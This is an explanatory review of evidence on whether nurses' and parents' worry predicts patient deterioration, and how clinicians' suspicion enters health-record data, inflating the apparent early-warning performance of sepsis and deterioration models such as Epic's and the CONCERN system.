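A nurse's worry is most valuable when the early warning score is too low to trigger an alarm. Douw and colleagues therefore studied patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly. Nurses had expressed worry significantly more often about patients who later deteriorated than about those who did not.

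How nurses responded to such worries is less clear. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covers a year of data from three surgical wards. Nurses were worried at 605 of the 18,727 measurements where vital signs were normal, or about 3%. They called the doctor 62 times, and more than half of the calls led to an intervention that the patient needed, which is a high rate for patients with normal vital signs. But nurses presumably called about the patients who worried them most, so the other 543 worries may well have been less accurate.

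According to the thesis quoted in *DENWIS*, the researchers counted vital signs as "normal" if staff measured them only once a day. Some worries may therefore have arisen during a shift when nobody took a reading that could have confirmed or contradicted them.

*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards with wireless sensors, found that a nurse-worry checklist could still help identify patients who deteriorated, even with continuous monitoring. A frequent reason for the nurses' worry was that the patient reported feeling worse, which no sensor on the ward measured.

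A Belgian scale has nurses mark how strongly each of nine signs is present, without using any measurements. The signs include a changed facial expression, a staring gaze, altered skin colour and being less able to speak. In *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale*, Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024) compared it with the National Early Warning Score in 313 patients. Ten of them died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The nurses' scale flagged 31 patients, including 9 of those 10, while the early warning score flagged 11, including 3 of the 10.

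About three in ten flagged patients had an event with either tool, so the nurses' flags were no more precise. The nurses flagged more patients and found more of the sick ones. But there were only ten events, so a few different outcomes would change these results. The sample was also unusual, because nurses filled in the scale when they could or when they sensed that something was wrong. Of the patients they flagged, 90% had come in for planned care, compared with about a quarter of those they didn't flag.

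### How often a worried nurse is right

At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, about 150 staff helped design a simpler tool, the Worry Factor. A score of 0 or 1 means the nurse does not think the patient is deteriorating, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 express increasing worry. For *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) collected scores from four wards over 3,551 hospitalizations, at the start of each shift and whenever a nurse's view changed.

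The nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations. For each one, three reviewers who did not know the score examined the case and judged whether the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor at the bedside. At least two of the three agreed with the nurse in 380 cases (77%). Romero-Brufau and colleagues call this share "accuracy", but it covers only flagged cases, so it doesn't show how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

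Reviewers confirmed 79% of the flags from nurses with more than a year of experience and 68% of those from nurses with less. Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on practice and feedback would predict a gap like this. But the comparison only separates the first year from all later ones, so it doesn't show whether a nurse with twenty years' practice is more accurate than one with three.

How often a nurse's worry proves correct also depends on which outcome is counted. On an average day, a patient on these wards had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. After a worry score of 3 or 4 the chance was 2.6%, and after a score of 4 it was 5.8%. The likelihood ratios, 17.8 and 40.4, are very high, but about 37 of every 38 scores of 3 or 4 were not followed by a transfer within a day.

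The 77% and the 2.6% are compatible because most deteriorations do not lead to an intensive care transfer. The wards had only 76 transfers, so at least 304 of the 380 confirmed deteriorations ended without one. A hospital that judged its nurses by transfers alone would class most of the 380 as false alarms, although the reviewers thought a doctor should have come.

The Worry Factor had an AUROC of 0.92 for transfer within 24 hours, or 0.96 when all five levels were kept separate. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that this is higher than most published early warning scores achieve, but those scores were tested on other patients in other hospitals. In the Dutch cohort, which tested both on the same patients, worry performed slightly worse than the early warning score. Part of the difference in results may come from the scales, since a yes-or-no answer leaves most pairs of patients tied and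 five levels can rank more of them.

Charge nurses, who oversee a ward, separately scored patients on 611 shifts and agreed with the bedside nurse 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. This is weak evidence that nurses judge patients alike, because they gave about 98% of patients a 0 or 1 at the start of a shift, and two people who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree about as often.

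### Asking families

Few parents or relatives can write in the chart. In 2020, after several critical incidents, the Melbourne health service Monash Health began asking parents and other carers, before every set of vital signs after triage, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" Parents helped write the question, which was meant to separate worry about deterioration from the ordinary concern that brings any family to hospital. Hoffman's *Is a parent's instinct more powerful than objective metrics?* describes how staff followed up a yes by asking what had changed and what the concern was.

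*When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 26 months of results. Of 73,845 eligible emergency presentations, 24,239 had at least one recorded answer. Of the 189,708 answers, 4.7% were yes, although some clinicians had predicted that every parent would be worried.

The 4.7% is a fair measure of how often staff will hear a yes, but the average family answered about eight times. *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, from the paediatric education site Don't Forget the Bubbles, reports that 4,721 of the children, or 19.5%, had a carer who said yes at least once.

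Among children whose carers had said yes, 6.9% went into intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. For mechanical ventilation, the figures were 1.1% and 0.2%. The crude odds ratio for intensive care was 4.04, which is where the phrase "around four times more likely" in Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* comes from.

Mills and colleagues adjusted for age, triage category, arrival by ambulance, abnormal vital signs and several social factors. The odds ratio fell to 1.72 for intensive care (interval 1.40 to 2.11) and was 1.85 for ventilation. Worry was not linked with death after adjustment, but there were too few deaths to rule out a link. Adjustment removed about 60% of the crude association with intensive care, measured on the log scale. Worried parents had children who looked sicker, and the hospital had already recorded much of what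 made the children look sick.

The remaining 1.72 is the relevant figure for a model that reads those same fields. It is higher than the adjusted odds ratio of 1.11 in the English study of doctors' gut feeling, but the English researchers adjusted for pallor, energy and other detailed findings, and the Melbourne researchers did not. They also did not adjust for chronic illness, as Don't Forget the Bubbles notes. A child with a serious heart condition is more likely to need intensive care and probably has a more watchful parent, and the diagnosis is already in the record.

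HealthDay (2025) gives the corresponding figures for the vital signs, which range from 1.12 for an abnormal heart rate to 1.26 for an abnormal breathing rate. A parent's yes was more strongly associated with intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign. These figures do not show that a parent is a better guide than the vital signs taken together, because the model divides the vital signs' contribution among five measurements and the triage category, which also tends to reflect them. A fairer comparison would combine the vital signs into one score and test it with and without the parent's answer, as the Dutch researchers did for nurses.

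### From a strong association to a useful alarm

Of the 4,721 children whose families were worried, about 326 (6.9%) went into intensive care. If the hospital had treated every worried family as an alarm for critical illness, it would have had 13 or 14 false alarms for each true one. If the alarm were meant to find children who needed a ventilator, only about one in 90 would have been true.

The alarm would also have missed slightly more than half of the children who went into intensive care. Of the 19,518 children whose carers never said yes, 1.8%, or about 351, went into intensive care. From these counts, the likelihood ratio of a yes is about 2.6, close to the figure for alarm among Spanish general practitioners.

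Monash Health's *Trust the parents* describes a premature baby with a runny nose and reduced feeds whose mother brought him in because of a "bad feeling". He went into respiratory failure soon after they arrived, but recovered. Cases like his rightly persuade people, but nobody writes up the thirteen other families who worried and whose children did not become seriously ill.

Whether one in 14 is good enough depends on how staff respond to the alarm. It would be a poor reason to move a child to intensive care, but at Monash Health a yes led to a review by the bedside nurse and the treating doctor within half an hour, which is a much smaller step. Staff recorded just under 9,000 yes answers in 26 months, or about 11 a day. If they had recorded an answer for every eligible child, the number could have been up to three times as high, though probably not that high, since the children they missed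 may have been less ill.

A warning is also more useful if it comes early. In 1,898 cases the record showed both a worried carer and an abnormal vital sign. The worry came first in 19% of them (about 360), by a median of 7.3 hours. These children did not necessarily become critically ill, so the figures do not show how often a carer's warning came hours before an admission to intensive care.

### Who was asked, and how often

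Two thirds of the eligible presentations had no recorded answer. The analysis also left out children who had no carer with them, who moved to another hospital, or who lacked a full set of vital signs after triage. If staff tended to skip the question for children who looked well or went home quickly, both the 6.9% and the 1.8% are higher than they would be among all the children in the waiting room.

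Repeated asking could by itself link a parent's yes to intensive care, even if parents had no insight into their child's condition. Staff measure a very sick child's vital signs more often and for more days, so they also ask the question more often. A parent who answers thirty times is more likely to say yes at least once than an equally anxious parent who answers twice. Counting only the answers from the first few hours would largely remove this effect.

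Commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Parents' intuition helps anticipate the severity of illness in hospitalised children* (2025), Bernardino Oliva Fanlo, who studies hunches in medicine, praised the study but pointed out that the worried families' children had abnormal vital signs more often. He wanted separate results for worry that came before staff had documented the abnormality and worry that came after. A parent who sees a monitor flashing and staff hurrying into the room has good reason to report being worried, but isn't telling the staff anything new.

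The wording of the question seems to matter as well. For *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern*, Sever, Schlapbach and colleagues (2023) surveyed parents, nurses and doctors at two emergency departments in Queensland about children whom staff were already assessing for sepsis. The questions were about how severe the illness was, and 58% of parents expressed concern on every one. The parents' ratings had an AUROC of 0.53 for sepsis, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.57 for nurses and 0.63 for doctors. Adding the parents' ratings to six basic facts about the child, such as heart rate and chronic disease, raised the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.76.

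Parents are better placed to judge change than severity, so asking them about severity may be the wrong question. But the selection of children could also explain the result. Parental concern was one of the reasons staff considered sepsis, so many children with unworried parents never entered the study, which makes concern look less predictive among the children who did. Even in this group, parents' concern was associated with bacterial infection after adjustment, and with admission to intensive care before adjustment. Sever and colleagues excluded parents who did not speak English, whereas staff in Melbourne had the question translated when necessary.

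### Whether worry causes the admission it predicts

Worried nurses usually act on their worry. When Mayo nurses raised a patient's score to 2 or more, they called a doctor or other senior clinician in at least 93% of cases. After a score of 4, there was a 63% chance of a call to the rapid response team within 24 hours. Such calls are a poor test of the nurse's accuracy, because the worried nurse may well have made the call.

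A transfer to intensive care is a better test because someone else has to agree to it. The Mayo researchers also kept the scores out of the medical record and did not explain them to the doctors, although a nurse could mention a score on the phone. The reviewers' verdicts did not depend on a transfer, but the reviewers had the full record, and seeing what happened to the patient later may have made it easier to agree that the patient was deteriorating.

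In Melbourne the question was meant to make staff respond, so a parent's yes could have led to an intensive care admission that would not otherwise have happened. However, the adjusted association was about as strong for ventilation as for intensive care, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Doctors may move a child to intensive care as a precaution, but they are unlikely to ventilate one because a parent is worried.

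Prompt treatment can also make accurate worry look mistaken, because a child it keeps out of intensive care counts as a false alarm. The size of either effect is unknown because, as Don't Forget the Bubbles points out, it is unclear how often a recorded concern led to meaningful action. Only a study that changes how staff respond to worry and compares the outcomes could separate how well worry predicts outcomes from how much acting on it changes them.

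### What a set question records

Staff rarely record a family's worry unless they have a set question to ask. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns*, an interview study at two hospital sites, followed 12 adults who had deteriorated severely. Only one patient's case notes mentioned a relative's concern. Schemes that let families call for help themselves depend on someone being willing to speak up in an intimidating place, whereas at Monash Health it is the staff's job to ask.

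Since 30 September 2025, public hospitals in the Australian state of New South Wales have had to ask carers of babies and children the Melbourne question. Hoffman reports that staff must ask it with each set of vital signs, at least every four hours, and on ward rounds, at handovers and at medical reviews. The guidance requires the exact wording because "are you worried?" and "are you worried your child is getting worse?" are different questions.

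A recorded "no" is as useful to a model as a recorded "yes". When staff write down worry only if they choose to, a note that doesn't mention it can mean that the family was calm or that nobody spoke to them, and a model can't tell which. If staff ask on a schedule, they can record a dated answer either way, and a blank shows that nobody asked or nobody recorded the reply. A yes-or-no field still leaves out what the parent noticed, so it helps to store the reply to "What has changed?" as well.

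## How clinicians' suspicion enters the data that models learn from

Few hospitals have a field in the record for clinicians' worry, but their worry still affects what gets recorded. Suppose a nurse feels uneasy about a patient whose vital signs are normal. The nurse measures them again after one hour instead of four, then rings the doctor, who shares the unease and orders a lactate test, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Neither of them writes down a concern, but the record now has an extra set of observations at 2 a.m. and a lactate order at 3 a.m., and patients who are doing well rarely have either.

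A model trained on many such records can learn that these patients deteriorate more often than others, and can raise its risk estimate before the laboratory reports a result. Entries like these are care-process data, which record what staff did and when, as distinct from the results. They allow a model with no input for a patient's colour to respond indirectly when that colour alarms staff. But the model receives only the order, which doesn't show whether the doctor was responding to grey skin, to something the family said, or to a hospital rule that every feverish patient gets a lactate test.

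### What the timing of a test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals within one year. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether the patient was alive three years later. Timing included the hour, the day of the week, and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

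The white blood cell count, which often rises in an infection, is the clearest example. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived the three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one at that time. The normal result was the worse sign because doctors mostly see sick patients at 4 a.m. The interval between tests showed the same pattern. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, but over 95% among those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

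Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test usually did worse. The 22 exceptions were tests such as cholesterol, which doctors order at routine check-ups. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction based on age, sex and race. In 118 of those (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

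Suspicion explains only part of this pattern. A patient whose blood is taken at 4 a.m. is much more likely to be in hospital already than one tested at 4 p.m., when most patients are outpatients. Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained some but not all of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Wards also routinely take blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. For lactate, the result predicted survival better than the timing did, perhaps because doctors seldom order the test without a reason, so the hour adds little information beyond the order itself.

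Researchers can mistake clinicians' testing habits for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to staff taking more samples from the sicker patients.

### Predicting outcomes from the bill

If orders carry so much information, a model might do well without test results. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. Their model received the patient's demographic details, some facts about the admission, and the list of charges from the first calendar day, but no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. They compared it with a published model that used the full electronic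 record.

| Outcome | AUROC from charges and admission details | AUROC from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the two models' performance close, which is true for long stays and readmissions. It overstates the result for deaths, where the charges model ranked about 11 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly and the full-record model about 5. But the charges model had less data to work with. For a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m., it had only the half hour before midnight, while the full-record model always had 24 hours. The full-record model was also tested on different patients, at two hospitals its developers had tuned it for.

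A list of charges also reflects more than suspicion. Without any charges, age, insurance and the type of admission already accounted for most of the predictive power. By the end of the first day, doctors have often seen test results and acted on them. One heart attack patient's list includes two tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, followed by heparin and a bed with continuous heart monitoring. A doctor may well have ordered the heparin because of the troponin result, so the charges partly reveal that result too. The experiment therefore shows that what clinicians do in the first day predicts outcomes well, but not how much of this comes from unease they could not have justified with a measurement.

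The question in the paper's subtitle is whether such models stand on clinicians' shoulders or look over them. The answer hardly matters to a hospital manager planning next week's staffing, but it matters a great deal to the doctor who placed the order, who could count the same suspicion twice. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and orders a lactate test. If past patients with such orders had three times the usual odds of sepsis, the order raises the model's score. A doctor who takes the higher score as new evidence might triple the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

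Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that gives weight to the test order may still rate the patient as high risk, and the doctor may then look for an explanation that doesn't exist.

### Cutting off the record at the first order

Researchers can test whether a model depends on clinicians' suspicion by evaluating only the predictions it made before clinicians began to act. Several teams have done this with the sepsis models that Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, supplies to hundreds of American hospitals.

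*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the early version of the sepsis model, which recalculated each patient's score every 20 minutes and included antibiotics among its inputs. The data covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

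The researchers gave each hospital stay the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When they also excluded scores produced after the first of those orders, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model would then have flagged only one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

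Removing predictions made after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while removing those made after an order for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports the 0.53 as "53% of patients who got sepsis", but an AUROC is a share of pairs, not of patients. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model helped patients.

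The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 probably overstates how much the Epic model relied on clinicians' suspicion. An earlier cut-off gives any model less data, and the median number of orders on file for the sepsis patients dropped from 79 to 22. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The simple model lost 0.09 without using orders and the Epic model lost 0.15, so the orders may account for less than half of the Epic model's drop.

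The scoring method may also explain how a model could do worse than guessing. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, enough time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, so one with none of the listed orders could receive about 250. The highest of 250 scores is more likely to be high by chance than the highest of 15. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, object to this kind of comparison because the two groups have different time windows. They believe it usually makes a model look better than it is, but with windows this unequal it could do the opposite.

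### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. When the model correctly flagged a patient before that order, the median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

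That is much better evidence of early warning than there was for the first version, but a second evaluation complicates it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the updated model on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they removed predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed those made after the first lactate order.

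The result for cultures and antibiotics is less reassuring than it looks, because Dutta and colleagues dated the start of sepsis, under this definition, from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. They had therefore already excluded nearly all the predictions made after those orders. Only the lactate order was a real test, and the model did noticeably worse when predictions made after it were removed. Part of that fall may come from a change in which patients remained in the comparison. A measure of precision, which depends on how common sepsis is in the group, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. If the remaining patients were mostly ones whom doctors had thought ill enough for a lactate test, telling them apart would be harder for any model.

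| Evaluation | Model | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | Early Epic model | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Wong and colleagues | Updated Epic model | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Updated Epic model | 0.89 | 0.75 (lactate orders only) |

All of these figures use only the highest score from each hospital stay. But a nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. Tuttle and colleagues tested the updated model at three other hospitals, without tuning it to local patients. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By that standard, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals that tune the model do better, and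 Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight hours.

The definition of sepsis limits all these tests of the updated model. A patient counts as having Sepsis-3 only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore leaves out untreated sepsis. The tests can show that the model flags some patients before their doctors act, but not that it finds patients the doctors would have missed altogether.

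The formal start of sepsis is also a late point from which to measure an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts sepsis three or four hours ahead, like those in the 2026 review of early screening, could therefore still alert clinicians after they would have started treatment. Clinicians may be slower on a busy ward, though, where no survey has prompted them to think about sepsis.

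### Why this is not ordinary leakage

Kamran and colleagues call the problem "label leakage". Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that it differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a model is tested with information it could not have had when it made the prediction, such as a discharge code that staff add after the patient has gone home. Developers can prevent ordinary data leakage by using only the record as it stood at the moment of each prediction.

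A lactate order passes that check because it was already in the record when the model made its prediction. But if a hospital buys the model to warn staff before they suspect anything, the order won't exist yet when the warning is needed. A model whose inputs are all correctly timestamped can therefore still depend on a clinician having noticed the problem first.

Deleting the orders from the inputs would not solve this, because a worried nurse also measures vital signs more often, and a model that reads only vital signs can still pick up the worry from the number of readings. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to state when in a patient's care the model is meant to help, trace where its main inputs come from, and test it on predictions made at that stage. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* is a partial example. It describes a model built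 on blood tests, names orders prompted by suspicion as a source of bias, and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions.

To test a model at the stage before clinicians have recognised a problem, researchers need to know when recognition happened, which they cannot observe directly. Yang and colleagues propose a recognition proxy, an event in the record that researchers choose in advance to stand for it. A note such as "suspected bile leak" records the suspicion most directly, but doctors write such notes inconsistently and often late. A test order has a precise time but may be routine. The start of treatment is unambiguous but usually later still. Because the choice of proxy can change the result, they ask researchers to repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies. For Epic's updated model, Wong and colleagues found that the choice of order used as the cut-off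 made little difference, but Dutta and colleagues found a clear drop in performance under Sepsis-3 only when they used the lactate order.

Showing that a model recognised a change in the patient before the staff did takes more than a correct prediction of a later complication, because a model could make that prediction from the patient's age and operation without detecting any change. Reviewers must first establish when the change became recognisable. They read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened next, and judge at each point whether the patient has departed from the expected course. The records of patients who later had complications are mixed with those of patients who did not.

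In an invented example, a patient is recovering from pancreatic surgery. Reviewers who see the record up to 6 a.m. find nothing wrong, but those who see it up to noon agree that the drain output is abnormal. The change therefore became recognisable between 6 a.m. and noon. The surgical team orders an unplanned test of the drain fluid at 8 p.m., which serves as the recognition proxy. If the model's first alert came at 5 a.m., it was a forecast, since there was no recognisable change to detect. An alert at 9 a.m. is ambiguous. An alert at 3 p.m. came after the change was recognisable and five hours before the proxy. This is the evidence needed to support the claim, provided the model also performs well across other patients.

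Yang and colleagues propose this test but do not try it on a real model. The reviewing would take a lot of expert time, although they suggest limiting it to a sample. The test also misses unrecorded context, because "recognisable" means recognisable from the record. If a nurse noticed at 4 a.m. that the patient had a strange look in his eyes and did not chart it, the reviewers would still date the change from the morning. A model could therefore pass the test even if it detected the change eight hours after the nurse did.

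### Using the traces on purpose

Other researchers see the same traces as useful. The Healthcare Process Model-ExpertSignals framework (HPM-ExpertSignals), from a group that studies how nurses' concerns show up in their charting, has three steps: finding patterns in how clinicians use the record system, interpreting those patterns as signs of the clinicians' knowledge and decisions, and using them to predict outcomes. In its own work, the group looks at how often nurses enter observations in the flowsheet, the grid for timed observations, and interprets more frequent charting as a sign of concern. The group built CONCERN, a warning system, partly on this idea and has tested it in a randomized trial.

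In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) asked how much charting frequency adds to vital signs. They used 63,285 intensive-care stays from a database covering 208 American hospitals. The patient died or had a cardiac arrest in 3,420 of the stays (5.4%). For each patient, they used the 24 hours of data ending 12 hours before the death, arrest or discharge.

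Nurses had recorded vital signs more often for the patients who deteriorated. Over those 24 hours, these patients had an average of 37.5 heart rate readings, compared with 24.7 for the others, and 12.0 temperature readings, compared with 7.0. Both groups averaged 1.3 written notes. This fits the idea that nurses' concern affects how often they check patients before it affects their notes.

Wan and colleagues compared their models using the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) and sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients who are flagged). It is twice their product divided by their sum. An early warning score based on vital signs had a precision of 0.12 and a sensitivity of 0.24, for an F-measure of 0.16. A model that used only the frequency of charting reached 0.19, and a model that used both reached 0.25.

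| Model | Precision | Sensitivity | F-measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Charting frequency | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The vital-sign score gave about seven false alarms for each true one, and the combined model gave about three. The number of readings did at least as well as the score computed from their values.

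But the comparison was uneven, because the vital-sign score used standard points and a fixed cut-off, while Wan and colleagues fitted the other two models to the data. Some of the gain from 0.16 to 0.25 may therefore come from the fitting. Comparing the two fitted models, at 0.19 and 0.25, is fairer, but it shows what vital signs add to charting frequency. To show what charting frequency adds to vital signs, Wan and colleagues would have needed a fitted model that used vital signs alone.

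It is also uncertain how much of the charting reflects a nurse's concern. Nurses often measure more frequently because a doctor has asked them to or because an early warning score requires it, and the count then partly repeats what the vital signs already showed. The time window is another problem. For patients who survived, it covered the last day and a half before discharge, except the final 12 hours. Staff may already have been planning to send many of these patients home, and so had less reason to keep checking them. Some of the model's success may therefore come from identifying patients who were about to leave.

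The link between how often nurses chart and how concerned they are is also easy to disrupt. If nurses learned that frequent charting raised a patient's score, some might chart more to get a doctor's attention. Software that drafts the record automatically could break the link altogether.

### Suspicion that left no trace

These studies all start from the record, so they can examine suspicion only when it led someone to do something that was recorded. On the three surgical wards described earlier, nurses who were worried despite normal vital signs called the doctor only about one time in ten. Researchers know about the other worries because they asked the nurses to report them. In an ordinary record, some of those worries might have appeared as an extra set of observations, and others would not have appeared at all.

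In the data, such a patient looks the same as one whom nobody was worried about. A model that has learned to associate orders and extra readings with danger will tend to give a lower risk score when they are absent. It is therefore most likely to underestimate the risk when a nurse hesitated to call, or when a parent spoke up and the doctor did nothing. These are the patients who most needed a second check, and testing the model against the record might not reveal the error. If a patient died of sepsis without a culture or antibiotics, the Sepsis-3 definition would class the case as non-sepsis, and the model's low score would count as correct.

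Using an earlier cut-off doesn't solve this. A doctor may have been uneasy for three hours before ordering the lactate test, and may already have asked for closer observation or moved the patient nearer to the nurses' station. Predictions from those hours count as "before recognition", even though the doctor's unease may already have shaped the data they use. Yang and colleagues accept that their method can show that a model was ahead of the proxy, but not that it was ahead of the clinician.

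Asking nurses directly can capture worry that leaves no other trace in the data. But the Dutch researchers who combined nurses' worry indicators with an early warning score used a score based only on vital signs. Some of the improvement they found might disappear in a model that also included how often nurses went back to check on the patient.

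## Trials and hospital programmes that act on worry

A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it in time. The cohort studies show that nurses' and families' worry often precedes deterioration, but they don't show that patients do better when a doctor is told about it. The largest experiment on this question is a trial of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), the warning system built on nurses' charting habits. Hospitals also let worried nurses and relatives call for help directly, which is an older and simpler method.

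### A score built from nurses' charting

Nurses already write down many of their concerns, but colleagues rarely read them. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* gives the example of comments attached to flowsheet entries. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but the electronic record has no equally visible signal. CONCERN's developers wanted to add one without asking nurses to fill in anything new.

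The software mainly uses the timing and frequency of nurses' entries, but it also counts drugs that a nurse withholds. Rossetti (2024), in the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a patient who is due a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart. The patient's heart rate is usually about 90 but is now around 60, so the nurse withholds the dose. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025), mentions of concern in the nurses' written notes add a small further signal.

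Every hour, the software uses the past 24 hours of data to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. It shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, without interrupting them with an alarm. Anyone on the team can double-click the icon to see which factors determined the score, how it has changed over up to 72 hours, and how the patient compares with others in the hospital.

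*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was more than 97% accurate on past data. This is weak evidence of the model's usefulness, because most patients don't deteriorate on a given day and a model that classed every patient as safe would also be right most of the time. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) gives more useful figures. On ordinary wards the model had a precision of 0.81 and found 64% of the deteriorations, while in intensive care it had a precision of 0.43 and found 59%. Some of the events it learned to predict, such as calls to a rapid response team, were decisions by staff, so part of this success may again come from clinicians who had already begun to react.

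### The trial in 74 units

The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units (53 ordinary wards and 21 intensive care units) either to show the score or to carry on as usual. The units belonged to four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States, and the trial ran for a year in each system between October 2020 and October 2022. It covered 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than 24 hours. The researchers left out patients in palliative care and those with an order not to resuscitate or intubate.

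Patients died in 0.55% of stays with the score and 0.95% without it. NEJM Journal Watch equates this to one fewer death per 250 patients. The hazard ratios in the table compare the rate of each event at any given time with and without the score, adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, chronic illness, health system and time in intensive care.

| First event of the stay | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
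|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |

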